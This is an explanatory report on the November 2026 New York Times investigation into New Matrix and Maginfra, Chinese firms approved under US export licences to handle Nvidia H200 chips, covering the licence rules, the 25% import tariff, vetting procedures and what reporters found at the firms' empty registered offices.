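# The November 2026 investigation of Chinese firms approved to handle Nvidia AI chips

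## The chips, the December 2025 decision and the approved firms

On 7 November 2026 The New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department had approved a little-known Chinese company, New Matrix, to build Nvidia's H200 artificial-intelligence chips into servers. The company was 17 months old. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, the Turkish version of the article (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), describes its registered address on the edge of Beijing as an empty shell. In September the newspaper found an apparently unused office at another approved firm, Maginfra. Company records and analysts link both firms to Chinese companies under US trade restrictions. These findings come from reporters and analysts, and no government has ruled that either firm is a shell company (a registered company with little or no staff, premises or business of its own). No public evidence so far shows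 that chips licensed for them reached a forbidden user.

### What an H200 is

The H200 is a graphics processing unit, a chip that carries out very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Its American designer, Nvidia, sells it for data centres, where companies use it to train and run AI models. The H200 and its predecessor, the H100, both belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation. The main difference is that the H200 has more high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory, and so processes data more quickly, according to LexisNexis' *U.S. to allow Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China, Trump says* (2025). A typical server holds eight H200s, along with ordinary processors, networking, power supplies and cooling, and a large data centre links thousands of these servers.

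The H200 is no longer Nvidia's best chip. It belongs to the Hopper generation, which came before Blackwell and then Rubin. Lilly, in *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*, counts Hopper as two generations old since Nvidia introduced its Vera Rubin products at the CES trade show in January 2026.

The H200 is still a large step up from what Chinese firms could legally buy before. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* puts it at more than six times the power of the H20, which Nvidia previously had permission to export to China. The measure US regulators use, "total processing performance", gives the same ratio. It multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. At 8 bits, the H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second and scores roughly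 15,800, while the H20 performs 296 trillion and scores about 2,400.

### Export controls, licences and the Entity List

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, under President Joe Biden. The main reason, according to the German broadcaster DW, was concern that the Chinese military could use them. The 2022 rule covered chips that scored 4,800 or more on essentially the measure above and also had very fast connections to other chips. An H200 scores more than three times that threshold. Nvidia designed slower models for Chinese customers, the government tightened the thresholds a year later, and Nvidia then produced the H20 to stay below them.

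The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls, decides on export licences and investigates violations. An export licence is US government permission to send a controlled product to named parties, usually with conditions attached. The exporter applies for it and lists the foreign company as a party to the transaction. So in news reports that Washington "approved" a Chinese firm, "approved" presumably means that BIS granted a licence naming that firm as a party.

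BIS judges applications under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", it rejects an application unless the applicant can show a strong reason for an exception, while under "case-by-case review" officials weigh each application on its facts.

Separately, the Commerce Department keeps the Entity List, a frequently expanded list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled US goods without a licence. In November 2026, the department added Megaspeed and six affiliates because it suspected diversion of advanced AI chips to China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026). Diversion means passing licensed goods to a user or use that the licence does not allow. The older listings of the server maker Inspur (2023) and the private equity firm Wise Road (2024) are more relevant here, because analysts link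 Maginfra to Inspur and New Matrix to Wise Road. Since the list identifies organisations by name, it matters who is behind a company that is not on it.

### How H200 sales became possible

In August 2025, the Trump administration proposed licensing exports of the H20 chip in return for 15% of the revenue (Caixin Global, 2026). On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and elsewhere, and that "25% will be paid to the United States of America". Fortune (2025) reported that the permission did not cover Blackwell and Rubin chips.

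Fortune also describes the disagreement behind the decision. Selling advanced chips to China could help it compete with the United States in AI, but refusing to sell them leaves Chinese developers to build on other companies' hardware, and American officials would rather they depend on Nvidia's. The Bureau of Industry and Security favored selling. In its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler argued that H200 sales "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Beijing had told Chinese companies to avoid US technology, so it was unclear from the start how many chips Nvidia would sell as a result of the decision.

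The legal change came from a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule, not from the social media post. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, moved the H200, AMD's comparable MI325X and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided that the exporter meets a list of conditions. This gave each application a real chance but did not open the Chinese market to every buyer, because BIS and the other reviewing agencies still had to look at the companies involved. Swanson and colleagues stress that the Commerce Department had to vet those companies for national security risks before any sale, and report that New Matrix passed.

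### The 25% share is a tariff

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) calls the payment a surcharge, the legal news site JD Supra calls it a fee, and Caixin Global describes it as a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales. All three descriptions fit what Trump announced in December, but they don't explain that the government collects the money through an import tariff.

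Trump signed the proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026) on 14 January 2026. It puts a duty of 25% of the goods' value on certain advanced chips as they enter the United States. He issued it under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to restrict imports that threaten national security.

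An import duty seems an odd way to charge for sales to China, and it works only because of the route the chips must take:

1. A contract manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC, makes the H200. The January rule offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and an independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment on US soil first. Each chip therefore has to enter the US before going on to China, as Tom's Hardware describes.
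2. At the US border the 25% duty applies. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, repairs, research, startups and several other domestic uses. What remains is largely chips on their way out again, and the law firm White & Case reads the tariff that way in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*.
3. The chips leave for China and the government keeps the money. US customs law normally refunds most of the duty on goods that an importer re-exports, a refund known as drawback. One short clause of the proclamation rules it out. Without that clause the importer could claim most of the 25% back.

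The tariff and the export rule also use the same performance thresholds (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026), so the two are almost certainly linked.

Nvidia would owe a share of revenue only on completed sales, whereas the duty is due when a chip enters the United States, on its declared value, even if Chinese customs later blocks it. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications. Both rules raised difficulties for the 15% plan of August 2025, and a duty on imports appears to avoid them. The proclamation gives a different reason for the duty, the finding that the United States depends too heavily on foreign-made chips.

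### How many firms have approval

Reuters published the first substantial count in May 2026. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* cites the Reuters report that roughly ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s, including the internet groups Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. The computer maker Lenovo and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn had approval as distributors. Reuters relied on three unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to the passage quoted in Wccftech's *NVIDIA To Claw Back Lost China Market With H200 Approval*. At that point Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips.

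In July Reuters named two more approved firms, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and the server firm Maginfra, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200*. By November about two dozen firms had been approved, according to people familiar with the approvals cited in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times article. The summary lists the search company Baidu, the carmaker BYD and Tesla's Shanghai operation among them.

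Other coverage repeats the November figure without confirming it. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026) also gives about two dozen, while 三立新聞網's *美准中企經手輝達晶片 紐時揭兩公司辦公室空蕩、背景關係可疑* uses a looser Chinese phrase meaning "dozens". Both retell the same New York Times article, so this report uses "about two dozen", which has only one source.

The rise from ten firms to two dozen in six months may partly reflect a wider definition. Reuters counted firms cleared to *buy* H200s, while the November figure covers firms cleared to "buy or handle" them, which includes distributors and assemblers. Some of the increase is real, since the ZTE and Maginfra approvals came to light in between.

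The limit on chips per firm is less certain than the number of firms. The May reports gave a maximum of 75,000 per buyer, but a figure of up to 100,000 has also circulated. Times of AI reported only "tens of thousands" for each firm and added that none had yet reached its quota. That wording fits 75,000 better, though limits may well differ between firms. 75,000 chips would fill about 9,400 eight-chip servers. Wccftech multiplies the cap by ten buyers to get 750,000 chips, and compares this with the more than half a million AI chips that Elon Musk's company xAI alone had. These figures are limits on what firms may order and don't show how many chips were delivered.

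BIS does not publish the names of the companies it clears, and US law treats the contents of licence applications as confidential, so nobody outside the government can check these reports against an official list. Public information comes from unnamed officials and industry sources, who have named a few firms at a time. Times of AI mentions two more approved firms, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, both with reported ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. With those two and New Matrix, the reports above name fourteen companies. If the total is about two dozen, about ten remain unidentified.

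### Buyers, distributors and assemblers

The approved firms have different roles, which news coverage often blurs. Here, a buyer is a firm that acquires H200s for its own use. Alibaba and ByteDance would put them in their own data centres to work on their own models or rent out computing power. A distributor, such as Lenovo or Foxconn, takes chips from Nvidia and supplies them to approved customers. A server assembler builds the chips into finished AI computers for another company. The end user is whoever runs the machines. Of the firms named in news reports, normally only the buyers are end users.

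Reports disagree about the roles of even the large, well-known firms. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* lists Lenovo and Foxconn among the ten purchasers, while The Decoder describes them as distributors in addition to the ten.

The reporting is fairly clear that New Matrix was approved as an assembler. Swanson and colleagues write that the administration allowed it to integrate Nvidia's chips into AI computers, and 彭 (2026), in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*, likewise describes an approval to assemble H200s into servers for training and running AI models. The New York Times also treats Maginfra, another server firm, as an assembler. Yet the July report described Maginfra as cleared "to buy" H200s, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* calls both firms purchasers. In everyday language that may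 not be wrong, since an assembler can buy chips, build servers and sell the servers, but it gives the impression that New Matrix and Maginfra wanted the chips for themselves.

An assembler raises different concerns from a buyer. If a buyer has no office or staff, it is unclear where it would put thousands of chips that need a data centre. An assembler needs a factory, or a contract with someone who has one, and its registered office could be somewhere else. But because an assembler passes the chips on, even careful vetting settles little unless officials also know who its customers are, and no public report names a customer for New Matrix. There is also no public figure for how many chips New Matrix may handle, as the automated news digest AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) notes. The 75,000 limit comes from reports about buyers, and it is not known whether it applies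 to assemblers.

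## What the licence rules require

The January 2026 rule has no provisions for server assemblers. Its conditions on the Chinese side mostly concern the data centre where the chips end up and the people who log in to it. A firm like New Matrix would handle the chips on their way there, so it falls under general licensing regulations that date from 1996. The rule and those regulations set out what exporters and officials should do before a chip leaves the United States. They show which documents should be in the file on the New Matrix application and which checks officials could skip without breaking any rule. Because the file is confidential, it isn't possible to tell from the rules what officials did with the application.

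### The technical limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security sets two limits for case-by-case review. A chip's total processing performance (TPP) must be less than 21,000, and its "total DRAM bandwidth" must be less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the chip's working memory, and bandwidth is how fast data moves between memory and processor. The second limit matters because a chip running a language model spends much of its time fetching the model's numbers from memory, and slow memory can leave even a fast processor idle while it waits for them.

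The performance formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. These steps make up most of the computation in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers usually include that 2 in the speeds they publish, so a calculation that starts from those speeds doesn't need to multiply by 2 again. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the rules use its highest score.

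*BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, gives the H200's speed as 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The score is the same at 8 bits, because the chip is twice as fast on numbers half as long. Nvidia also advertises about double that 8-bit speed, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data. That would give a score above 31,000 and disqualify the chip, but the formula excludes speed gained this way.

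The H200's memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so the chip is at about three-quarters of both limits. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a score of about 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. BIS names both chips as examples and probably chose the limits to fit them. Nvidia's newer B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both limits, with a score of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. The limits apply to each chip separately and don't restrict how many chips a company connects.

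### What the applicant must certify

A licence application for a chip below the limits still faces a presumption of denial unless the applicant provides nine certifications. These refer to the "ultimate consignee", which is the main foreign party that receives the goods, as opposed to a shipping agent, and to "Know Your Customer" procedures, which are the checks a company makes on who its customers are.

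| Subject | What the applicant must give BIS | Where the facts come from |
|---|---|---|
| US sales and specifications | Units shipped to US customers, the chip's performance figures and an explanation of any changes to it | Applicant |
| US supply | Certification, with data, that the exports won't delay US orders or take factory capacity from US customers | Applicant |
| Volume | Evidence that exports to China and Macau stay within 50% of US shipments | Applicant |
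| Military use and listed parties | Confirmation that no military, weapons or Entity List party is involved or will get remote access | Applicant, about the other parties |
| Customer screening | A description of the recipient's Know Your Customer procedures | Ultimate consignee |
| Remote users | A list of intended cloud users who are in, or have their headquarters in, China, Macau or six other countries | Ultimate consignee or another party that knows |
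| Cloud rental | Verification that a recipient renting out computing power will follow the limits on users and on sharing AI models | Ultimate consignee, if necessary |
| Physical security | A description of security at the ultimate consignee | Applicant, about the consignee |
| Testing | Confirmation that a qualified US laboratory will review every shipment, with its name and address | Applicant and laboratory |

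The applicant answers for all nine requirements, including those that depend on facts only the Chinese recipient knows. An independent laboratory verifies only one of them, that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, be free of Chinese control and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It does not check who will receive the chips.

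The military condition is broad because, under US regulations, the term "military end user" includes the armed forces, the police and any company whose work is intended to support military uses. The definition depends on what a company does, so an ownership link to a military supplier would not be enough to make it one.

Remote access needs its own conditions because a company can use chips without possessing them. A Chinese data centre could keep its H200s at the licensed site and rent them to a military laboratory over the internet. So BIS asks for the names of intended remote users in advance. It also bars cloud operators from passing model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) to any end user not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS agrees. An assembler runs no cloud service and can't supply much of this information itself, so the applicant would have to get it from the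 assembler's customer.

In its press release on the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the "Chinese purchaser" must already have adopted customer screening. Under the rule itself, however, an applicant gets case-by-case review if it either provides the certifications or commits to submitting them before export. BIS could therefore approve a firm before seeing how it screens customers or protects its premises, so news of an approval doesn't prove that the paperwork was complete. BIS may be stricter in practice, because it writes in the rule's preamble that the application itself must list these measures.

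### The volume limit

The 50% limit applies to total shipments of a chip to China and Macau, not to each firm separately. The applicant compares that total with all shipments of the chip to US customers for use in the United States, from the chip's first commercial sale to the date of the application.

Suppose US customers have received 1,000,000 H200s by that date. The limit for China and Macau is then 500,000. If exporters have already shipped 450,000 under earlier licences, a new application can cover at most 50,000. A second application a year later could cover more, since US sales would have grown.

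BIS states the limit in units of the product in the preamble, but in total processing performance in the rule itself. The two measures are equivalent for a single model such as the H200, because every unit has the same score. If BIS counted different models together, each H20 sold to China would use up about a seventh as much of the allowance as an H200. The wording leaves some doubt about whether BIS combines models, and it issued the rule without a public comment period in which exporters could have asked.

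Some researchers estimate that the limit would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s, according to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. That would be more than twice as many comparable chips as Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. If two dozen firms each had a quota of 75,000, the total would be 1.8 million, so the firms could reach the overall limit well before they used up their individual quotas.

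### Filing an application for an assembler

Only someone in the United States may apply for a licence to export goods from the country, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*. The applicant is normally the exporter, which for H200s going to a Chinese server assembler would presumably be Nvidia or an American company that sells its products. A Chinese buyer can also arrange the export itself through an authorised US agent, who then applies for the licence.

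The applicant must disclose the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction. If it is unsure whether someone counts as a party, it should name them anyway and explain what they will do. The regulations define four foreign roles, and one company can fill several:

- The purchaser enters into the deal to buy the goods.
- An intermediate consignee takes possession as someone's agent, in order to deliver the goods.
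- The ultimate consignee receives them as a principal.
- The end user receives and ultimately uses them.

None of these roles is specific to assemblers. An assembler could be the purchaser, the ultimate consignee or both, and its customer should be listed as the end user. The choice matters because the conditions on customer screening and physical security apply to the ultimate consignee. If New Matrix had that role, its application should describe security at the place where it would receive the chips. If a data-centre operator had it, the application might describe security only at the data centre and give little more than a name and address for New Matrix. No public source gives New Matrix's role on the licence.

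A Chinese government document, the End-User Statement, should also name the end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) paper *People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* sets out this requirement for controlled goods worth more than $50,000 in total and controlled computers of any value. The importer obtains the statement from China's Ministry of Commerce, whose seal it carries. It also identifies the importer, exporter, end use, quantity and value. In some cases a statement signed by the consignee and purchaser can replace it, and shipments to Hong Kong are exempt. An exporter can usually apply for a licence before it has the statement but can't ship without it. BIS treats the statement as one factor in its decision and doesn't have to accept it.

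### How the departments review it

*Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gives the timetable for processing licence applications. BIS must consider each party's reliability and review any available intelligence. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application, though each can tell BIS that it doesn't need to see certain types. The H200 controls rest partly on "regional stability", which mainly concerns Defense and State, while Energy concentrates on nuclear risks.

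1. BIS has 9 days from registering the application to check it and either decide or send it to the other departments.
2. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that wants a denial must give reasons and cite the law. If it misses the deadline, BIS treats it as having no objection.
3. If the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee. Its chair considers their recommendations and decides within 14 days.
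4. A department that disagrees with the chair has 5 days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy. A Senate-confirmed official, or someone acting in such a post, must make the request. The committee decides by majority vote within 11 days.
5. The head of a dissenting department then has 5 days to appeal to the Export Administration Review Board, which the Secretary of Commerce chairs. It also votes within 11 days.
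6. A department that loses there has 5 days to appeal to the President.

These periods add up to 90 days, the overall limit for resolving an application or referring it to the President. Time spent on some steps, such as requests for more information and qualifying site checks, does not count toward the limit. BIS expected the January rule to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

When departments disagree over a licence, the chair of the Operating Committee makes the first decision alone. A former chair's article for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims explains that the chair is a civil servant employed by Commerce and describes the process as closed-door. Defense can't veto a licence at that stage. It has to find a senior official willing to appeal, and it can then lose a vote. An approval can therefore be lawful even if another department opposed it. This is relevant to later accounts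 of overridden objections and to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which reports that Under Secretary Kessler pressed staff to speed up approvals.

An applicant can contest a denial through a separate process. BIS must tell the applicant that it intends to deny the licence and allow 20 days for a response. After a final denial, the applicant has 45 days to appeal. The Chinese recipient is not the applicant, so it normally has to rely on the exporter to respond or appeal.

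### After approval

A licence normally lasts four years and caps the number of chips and their value. It covers only the parties, goods and uses described in the application. The exporter is responsible for the licence's proper use and must tell the other parties which conditions apply to them. If the licence requires it, the exporter must also get their written acknowledgement.

An assembler can pass finished servers to a customer without new permission if the licence lists that customer by name and location and no other condition prevents the transfer. Passing them to an unlisted company without permission would be diversion.

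If a purchaser or ultimate consignee moves to another address in the same country, the general regulations require neither a new licence nor a notification to BIS, although BIS can attach stricter conditions to a particular licence. An empty office at a registered address could therefore belong to a firm that had moved without anyone breaking the notification rules. But if a company on the licence changes ownership, BIS regards the change as material and tells the licensee to submit a new application.

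A false statement or concealed material fact in the application makes the licence void from the day BIS issued it. BIS can also revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice, and it can order a shipment back while it is in transit. These powers are strong until delivery, but after that their effect depends on BIS finding out what has happened to the chips.

### Visits and ownership checks before approval

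Neither the January rule nor the general licensing regulations require anyone to visit an assembler before BIS approves it, or to trace its full chain of ownership.

In the January rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security promises to "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, which could but need not include a visit. The general regulations also allow pre-licence checks to establish who a recipient is and whether it is reliable, but only if officials first decide that a check is necessary.

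Exporters have no duty to visit either. The closest thing to such a duty is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which calls a supplier's visit to the data centre a best practice and accepts independent auditors as an alternative. The guidance makes no such recommendation for an assembler's workshop or office.

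The same guidance tells exporters to evaluate a new customer's ownership, but only to find out whether its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another restricted country. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advises exporters to trace ultimate beneficial owners for the same reason. Tracing ownership helps expose a Chinese company behind a Malaysian or Singaporean one. New Matrix is openly Chinese, so an exporter could answer the headquarters question without learning who its shareholders are.

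One provision of the Affiliates Rule goes further, but it applies only to an exporter that knows a listed company is among a customer's owners. That exporter must work out the size of the stake or, if it can't, obtain any licence required. BIS suspended this duty from November 2025 until 9 November 2026, so it was not in effect when BIS approved the firms named in the reporting.

BIS must assess each party's reliability and look at available intelligence, so it could not ignore ownership entirely. But the rules set no specific ownership test. If officials missed a significant shareholder, they may have done that assessment badly.

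### Red flags

BIS also publishes warning signs of possible diversion, known as red flags. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS's "Know Your Customer" Guidance and Red Flags* has a general list of 29. They include a customer with little or no business background, an order whose ultimate owner or user is uncertain, and a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of an Entity List company. The 2025 guidance adds 11 for AI chips, such as:

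- The customer has little or no presence online.
- The final delivery or installation address is unknown.
- The customer shares an address with a restricted party, or has a similar one.
- The reported end user has no distinct premises of its own, only a virtual office or a law firm's address, for example.
- The data centre can't confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.

No one disputes that New Matrix was founded around June 2025, so it can't have received advanced AI chips before October 2022. The lack of such a history is the first flag on the AI list, and a founding date after October 2022 is the first thing BIS tells exporters to look for in a new customer. The "empty offices and unknown addresses" in the Tom's Hardware headline resemble the flags about premises and delivery, but the premises flag concerns the end user, and New Matrix, as an assembler, would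 be building servers for someone else.

A single flag proves little. Every company in mainland China meets one of the 11, which is having an address in a country that requires a licence for these chips. But a very new firm with few signs of activity and an unknown final customer would justify questions.

The guidance requires the exporter to ask these questions. It may rely on what its customer says unless there are red flags, in which case it must investigate. It may go ahead if it finds a good explanation. If it still has concerns, it should either drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant information, for instance in a licence application. An H200 exporter has to apply for a licence anyway, so a red flag about New Matrix would not have blocked the application automatically. BIS would have made the judgement, provided that the exporter disclosed what it knew.

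### How end-use checks work in China

An end-use check is a visit by US officials to a foreign party to a transaction. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* describes two kinds. Officials carry out a pre-licence check before approval to establish whether the recipient is genuine and reliable. They carry out a post-shipment verification after export to see whether the goods are where they should be and the recipient is following the licence conditions. BIS can check consignees and other parties as well as end users, so it can visit an assembler. It has export control officers at the US embassy in Beijing.

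Those officers can't inspect a Chinese company on their own authority. They need the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce, under an understanding that the two governments reached in an exchange of letters in April 2004. The ministry that American officials must ask for access also certifies the end user on paper.

If the company or the Chinese government prevents a pre-licence check, BIS considers that when deciding on the licence. If BIS can't verify a company, it may scrutinise the company's later applications more closely. It can also put the company on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose reliability officials could not confirm, or on the Entity List. These measures are a stronger deterrent for a company that expects to keep buying American technology than for one set up to place a single large order.

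By visiting an assembler before approval, officials could see whether it had a factory, staff and a credible list of customers. To check the finished servers after they had left, officials would have to follow them to those customers and request access again each time.

Tang and Tran argue that verifying end use inside China is "structurally very difficult". Companies can redirect chips after import, and shell companies can hide who benefits. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which promotes sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, also blurs the line between permitted and forbidden uses. They conclude that the effect of the H200 conditions will depend less on how strict they are on paper than on how credibly the United States can audit them in a country where it has little leverage.

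Their memo, which draws on working group discussions, appeared in February 2026, before the press had named any of the approved firms. It identifies weaknesses in the system but offers no evidence about New Matrix or Maginfra. The first two problems are probably less serious for a company like Alibaba, which has well-known data centres and a large business to protect, than for a young assembler with unknown customers. The third applies to both. An inspector can count the servers in a data centre but can't tell from the count whether the people using them are working on a shopping assistant or a military planning system.

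Nvidia has developed software that can report which country a chip is in, but according to Tang and Tran it appears to work only on Blackwell chips. Early versions of such location checks are accurate to within a few hundred miles. They could help regulators notice that a chip has left its licensed country, but not that an H200 has moved from an approved firm in Beijing to a forbidden user across the city.

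## What reporters found at the registered addresses

American officials can't inspect a company in China without the Chinese government's cooperation. Reporters can visit its registered address, but they can't demand to see a lease or a payroll. The New York Times visited the registered addresses of two of the approved firms and published its findings on Maginfra in September 2026 and on New Matrix on 7 November.

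### New Matrix

New Matrix lists an address in a recently built high-tech industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a New York Times article republished in Singapore's Business Times, describes a "hollow grey shell" with wires hanging from the ceiling where lights should be. The building's directory doesn't include New Matrix. A receptionist and a manager at the park's nearby property management agency said they had no record of the company.

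AiSeek reports that as of 6 November, the day before the article appeared, New Matrix's website showed no employees, vacancies or company history. Times of AI reports that the company did not respond to the newspaper.

The New York Times concluded that there is little evidence in China that New Matrix "actually exists". This must mean as a working business, because the firm appears in Chinese corporate records. Those records name its owners, and the newspaper used them to look into who is behind it.

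The company was 17 months old, so it was created in about June 2025, six months before Trump allowed H200 sales. Its founders therefore weren't reacting to that decision, though they may have expected it or repurposed the company later. If BIS approved New Matrix under the January 2026 rule, the company was at least seven months old by then. The reporters checked the address much later, so what they saw doesn't establish what an official would have found when BIS made its decision.

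Some retellings have confused the location. The headline of 彭's article refers to a plant in the United States, although the text correctly gives north-west Beijing. The Tom's Hardware headline, which mentions "unknown addresses", is also misleading, since the reporters had an address and visited it. They could not find out where New Matrix does its work, if it does any.

### Maginfra

A New York Times reporter found a deserted site at Maginfra's listed address, with a locked room, empty furniture and no visible sign of a company, according to AiSeek. AiSeek doesn't give a date for the visit, but it was probably between July, when Reuters named Maginfra as an approved firm, and September. Maginfra had not answered a request for comment by the time the November article was published, 彭 reports.

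Less is known about Maginfra's age. 三立新聞網 describes both firms as newly founded but gives no founding dates. It also gives the Chinese names needed to search Chinese records, 新矩陣 for New Matrix and 至索 for what is apparently Maginfra. 新矩陣 means "new matrix" and is generic enough to make a web search difficult.

The timing of the visit matters more for Maginfra than for New Matrix. New Matrix's unit was bare and had no lights, so it would not have been a working office on any day. Maginfra's locked, furnished room could belong to a company whose few employees were out, although the lack of any sign makes that less likely. A second visit on another working day would help show whether Maginfra uses the room.

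Tom's Hardware writes that receptionists "at the buildings" did not know the companies. If that is accurate, it is a second piece of evidence against Maginfra. But The Business Times mentions only staff at New Matrix's park, so Tom's Hardware may have been paraphrasing loosely when it wrote "buildings".

### How the findings compare with the red flags

The warning signs that BIS publishes for exporters cover some of what the reporters found, but not all of it.

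| Finding | Closest BIS red flag | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| New Matrix dates from about June 2025 | Customer has no record of receiving advanced AI chips before October 2022 | Fully |
| New Matrix's website shows no company history, and little other information is available | Customer has little or no business background | Well, though missing information isn't proof of a missing background |
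| The same website and the scant results elsewhere online | Customer has little or no presence online | Mostly, since there is a website |
| New Matrix's unit is bare, and neither the directory nor the managers list the firm | End user has no distinct premises | Only by analogy, because New Matrix is an assembler |
| Maginfra's room is locked and apparently unused | End user has no distinct premises | Weakly, for the same reason and because there is a furnished room |
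| Neither firm answered the newspaper | Customer is evasive or reluctant to explain the end use | Hardly, because this flag concerns answers to the seller |

The empty unit is the more striking finding, but the best matches are the findings that required no travel. An exporter or a BIS official could have looked up New Matrix's founding date and website from Washington, assuming the website was equally bare at the time.

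Silence towards a newspaper is weak evidence, because a Chinese company with a US licence for a politically sensitive product has good reasons to avoid the American press whether or not it has something to hide. Refusing to tell Nvidia or BIS who its customers were would be far more serious, but no public report suggests that New Matrix did so.

### From an empty office to a shell company

A shell company largely lacks staff, premises and business. An empty registered office is direct evidence about premises, but only at that address. It is indirect evidence about staff, who might work elsewhere, and very weak evidence about whether the company does any business.

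Megaspeed, the chip buyer that the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in November 2026, shows that a company's office can be a poor guide to the size of its business. For The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, reporters followed the company's business listings to a near-empty office in Singapore and a dilapidated storefront outside Kuala Lumpur. Yet Megaspeed had bought Nvidia chips on an enormous scale and supplied them to data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia.

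That investigation also drew on much more evidence. Reporters visited sites in four countries, examined shipment records, company registrations, photographs and videos, and interviewed more than 30 people. In the New Matrix case, no shipment to the company has come to light.

How strongly an empty office suggests a shell company depends on how many genuine companies also have one. Suppose that 80% of shell companies and 20% of genuine young firms have nobody at their registered address. An empty office is then four times as likely with a shell as with a genuine firm, and someone who began with a 20% suspicion should raise it to 50%. If half of genuine young firms have nobody there, the suspicion should rise only to about 29%. These percentages are invented, and I know of no good figures for Chinese server firms. Inspecting the same office more closely wouldn't show which result is nearer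 the truth.

The three findings at the Beijing park also overlap. If New Matrix never used the unit, the directory would probably omit the company and the managers would probably not know it. Because the findings mostly point to the same fact, they are not three separate reasons to suspect that the company is a shell.

It would help to know how many addresses the reporters checked. If they visited only two and found both offices empty, that would suggest BIS has a general problem with small, little-known applicants, while two empty offices among many more visits would suggest a problem with those particular companies. Large approved firms such as Baidu and BYD aren't a useful comparison, since nobody doubts that they have offices.

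Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix may be a front company, meaning one that acts for another party and hides that party's role. They based their suspicion on corporate records and other Chinese-language information about its owners, not on the state of its office. An empty office isn't enough to identify a front, because a company that acts only for itself may have one too, and a front can have a busy office.

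### Innocent explanations

Every Chinese company must register an address, but many do their actual work elsewhere. Local governments and industrial parks offer incentives to attract registrations, and agents supply addresses to companies that don't need office space there. A server assembler has another reason to work away from its registered address, since factory space may be cheaper outside Beijing.

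This explanation fits the New Matrix findings fairly well, because the property managers might never have dealt with the company if an agent or a park authority provided its address. But Chinese company law treats the registered address as the location of a company's main administrative office. A company that has never worked there may be breaking Chinese registration rules, even if it has broken no American ones. New Matrix could have cleared this up by giving the newspaper another address.

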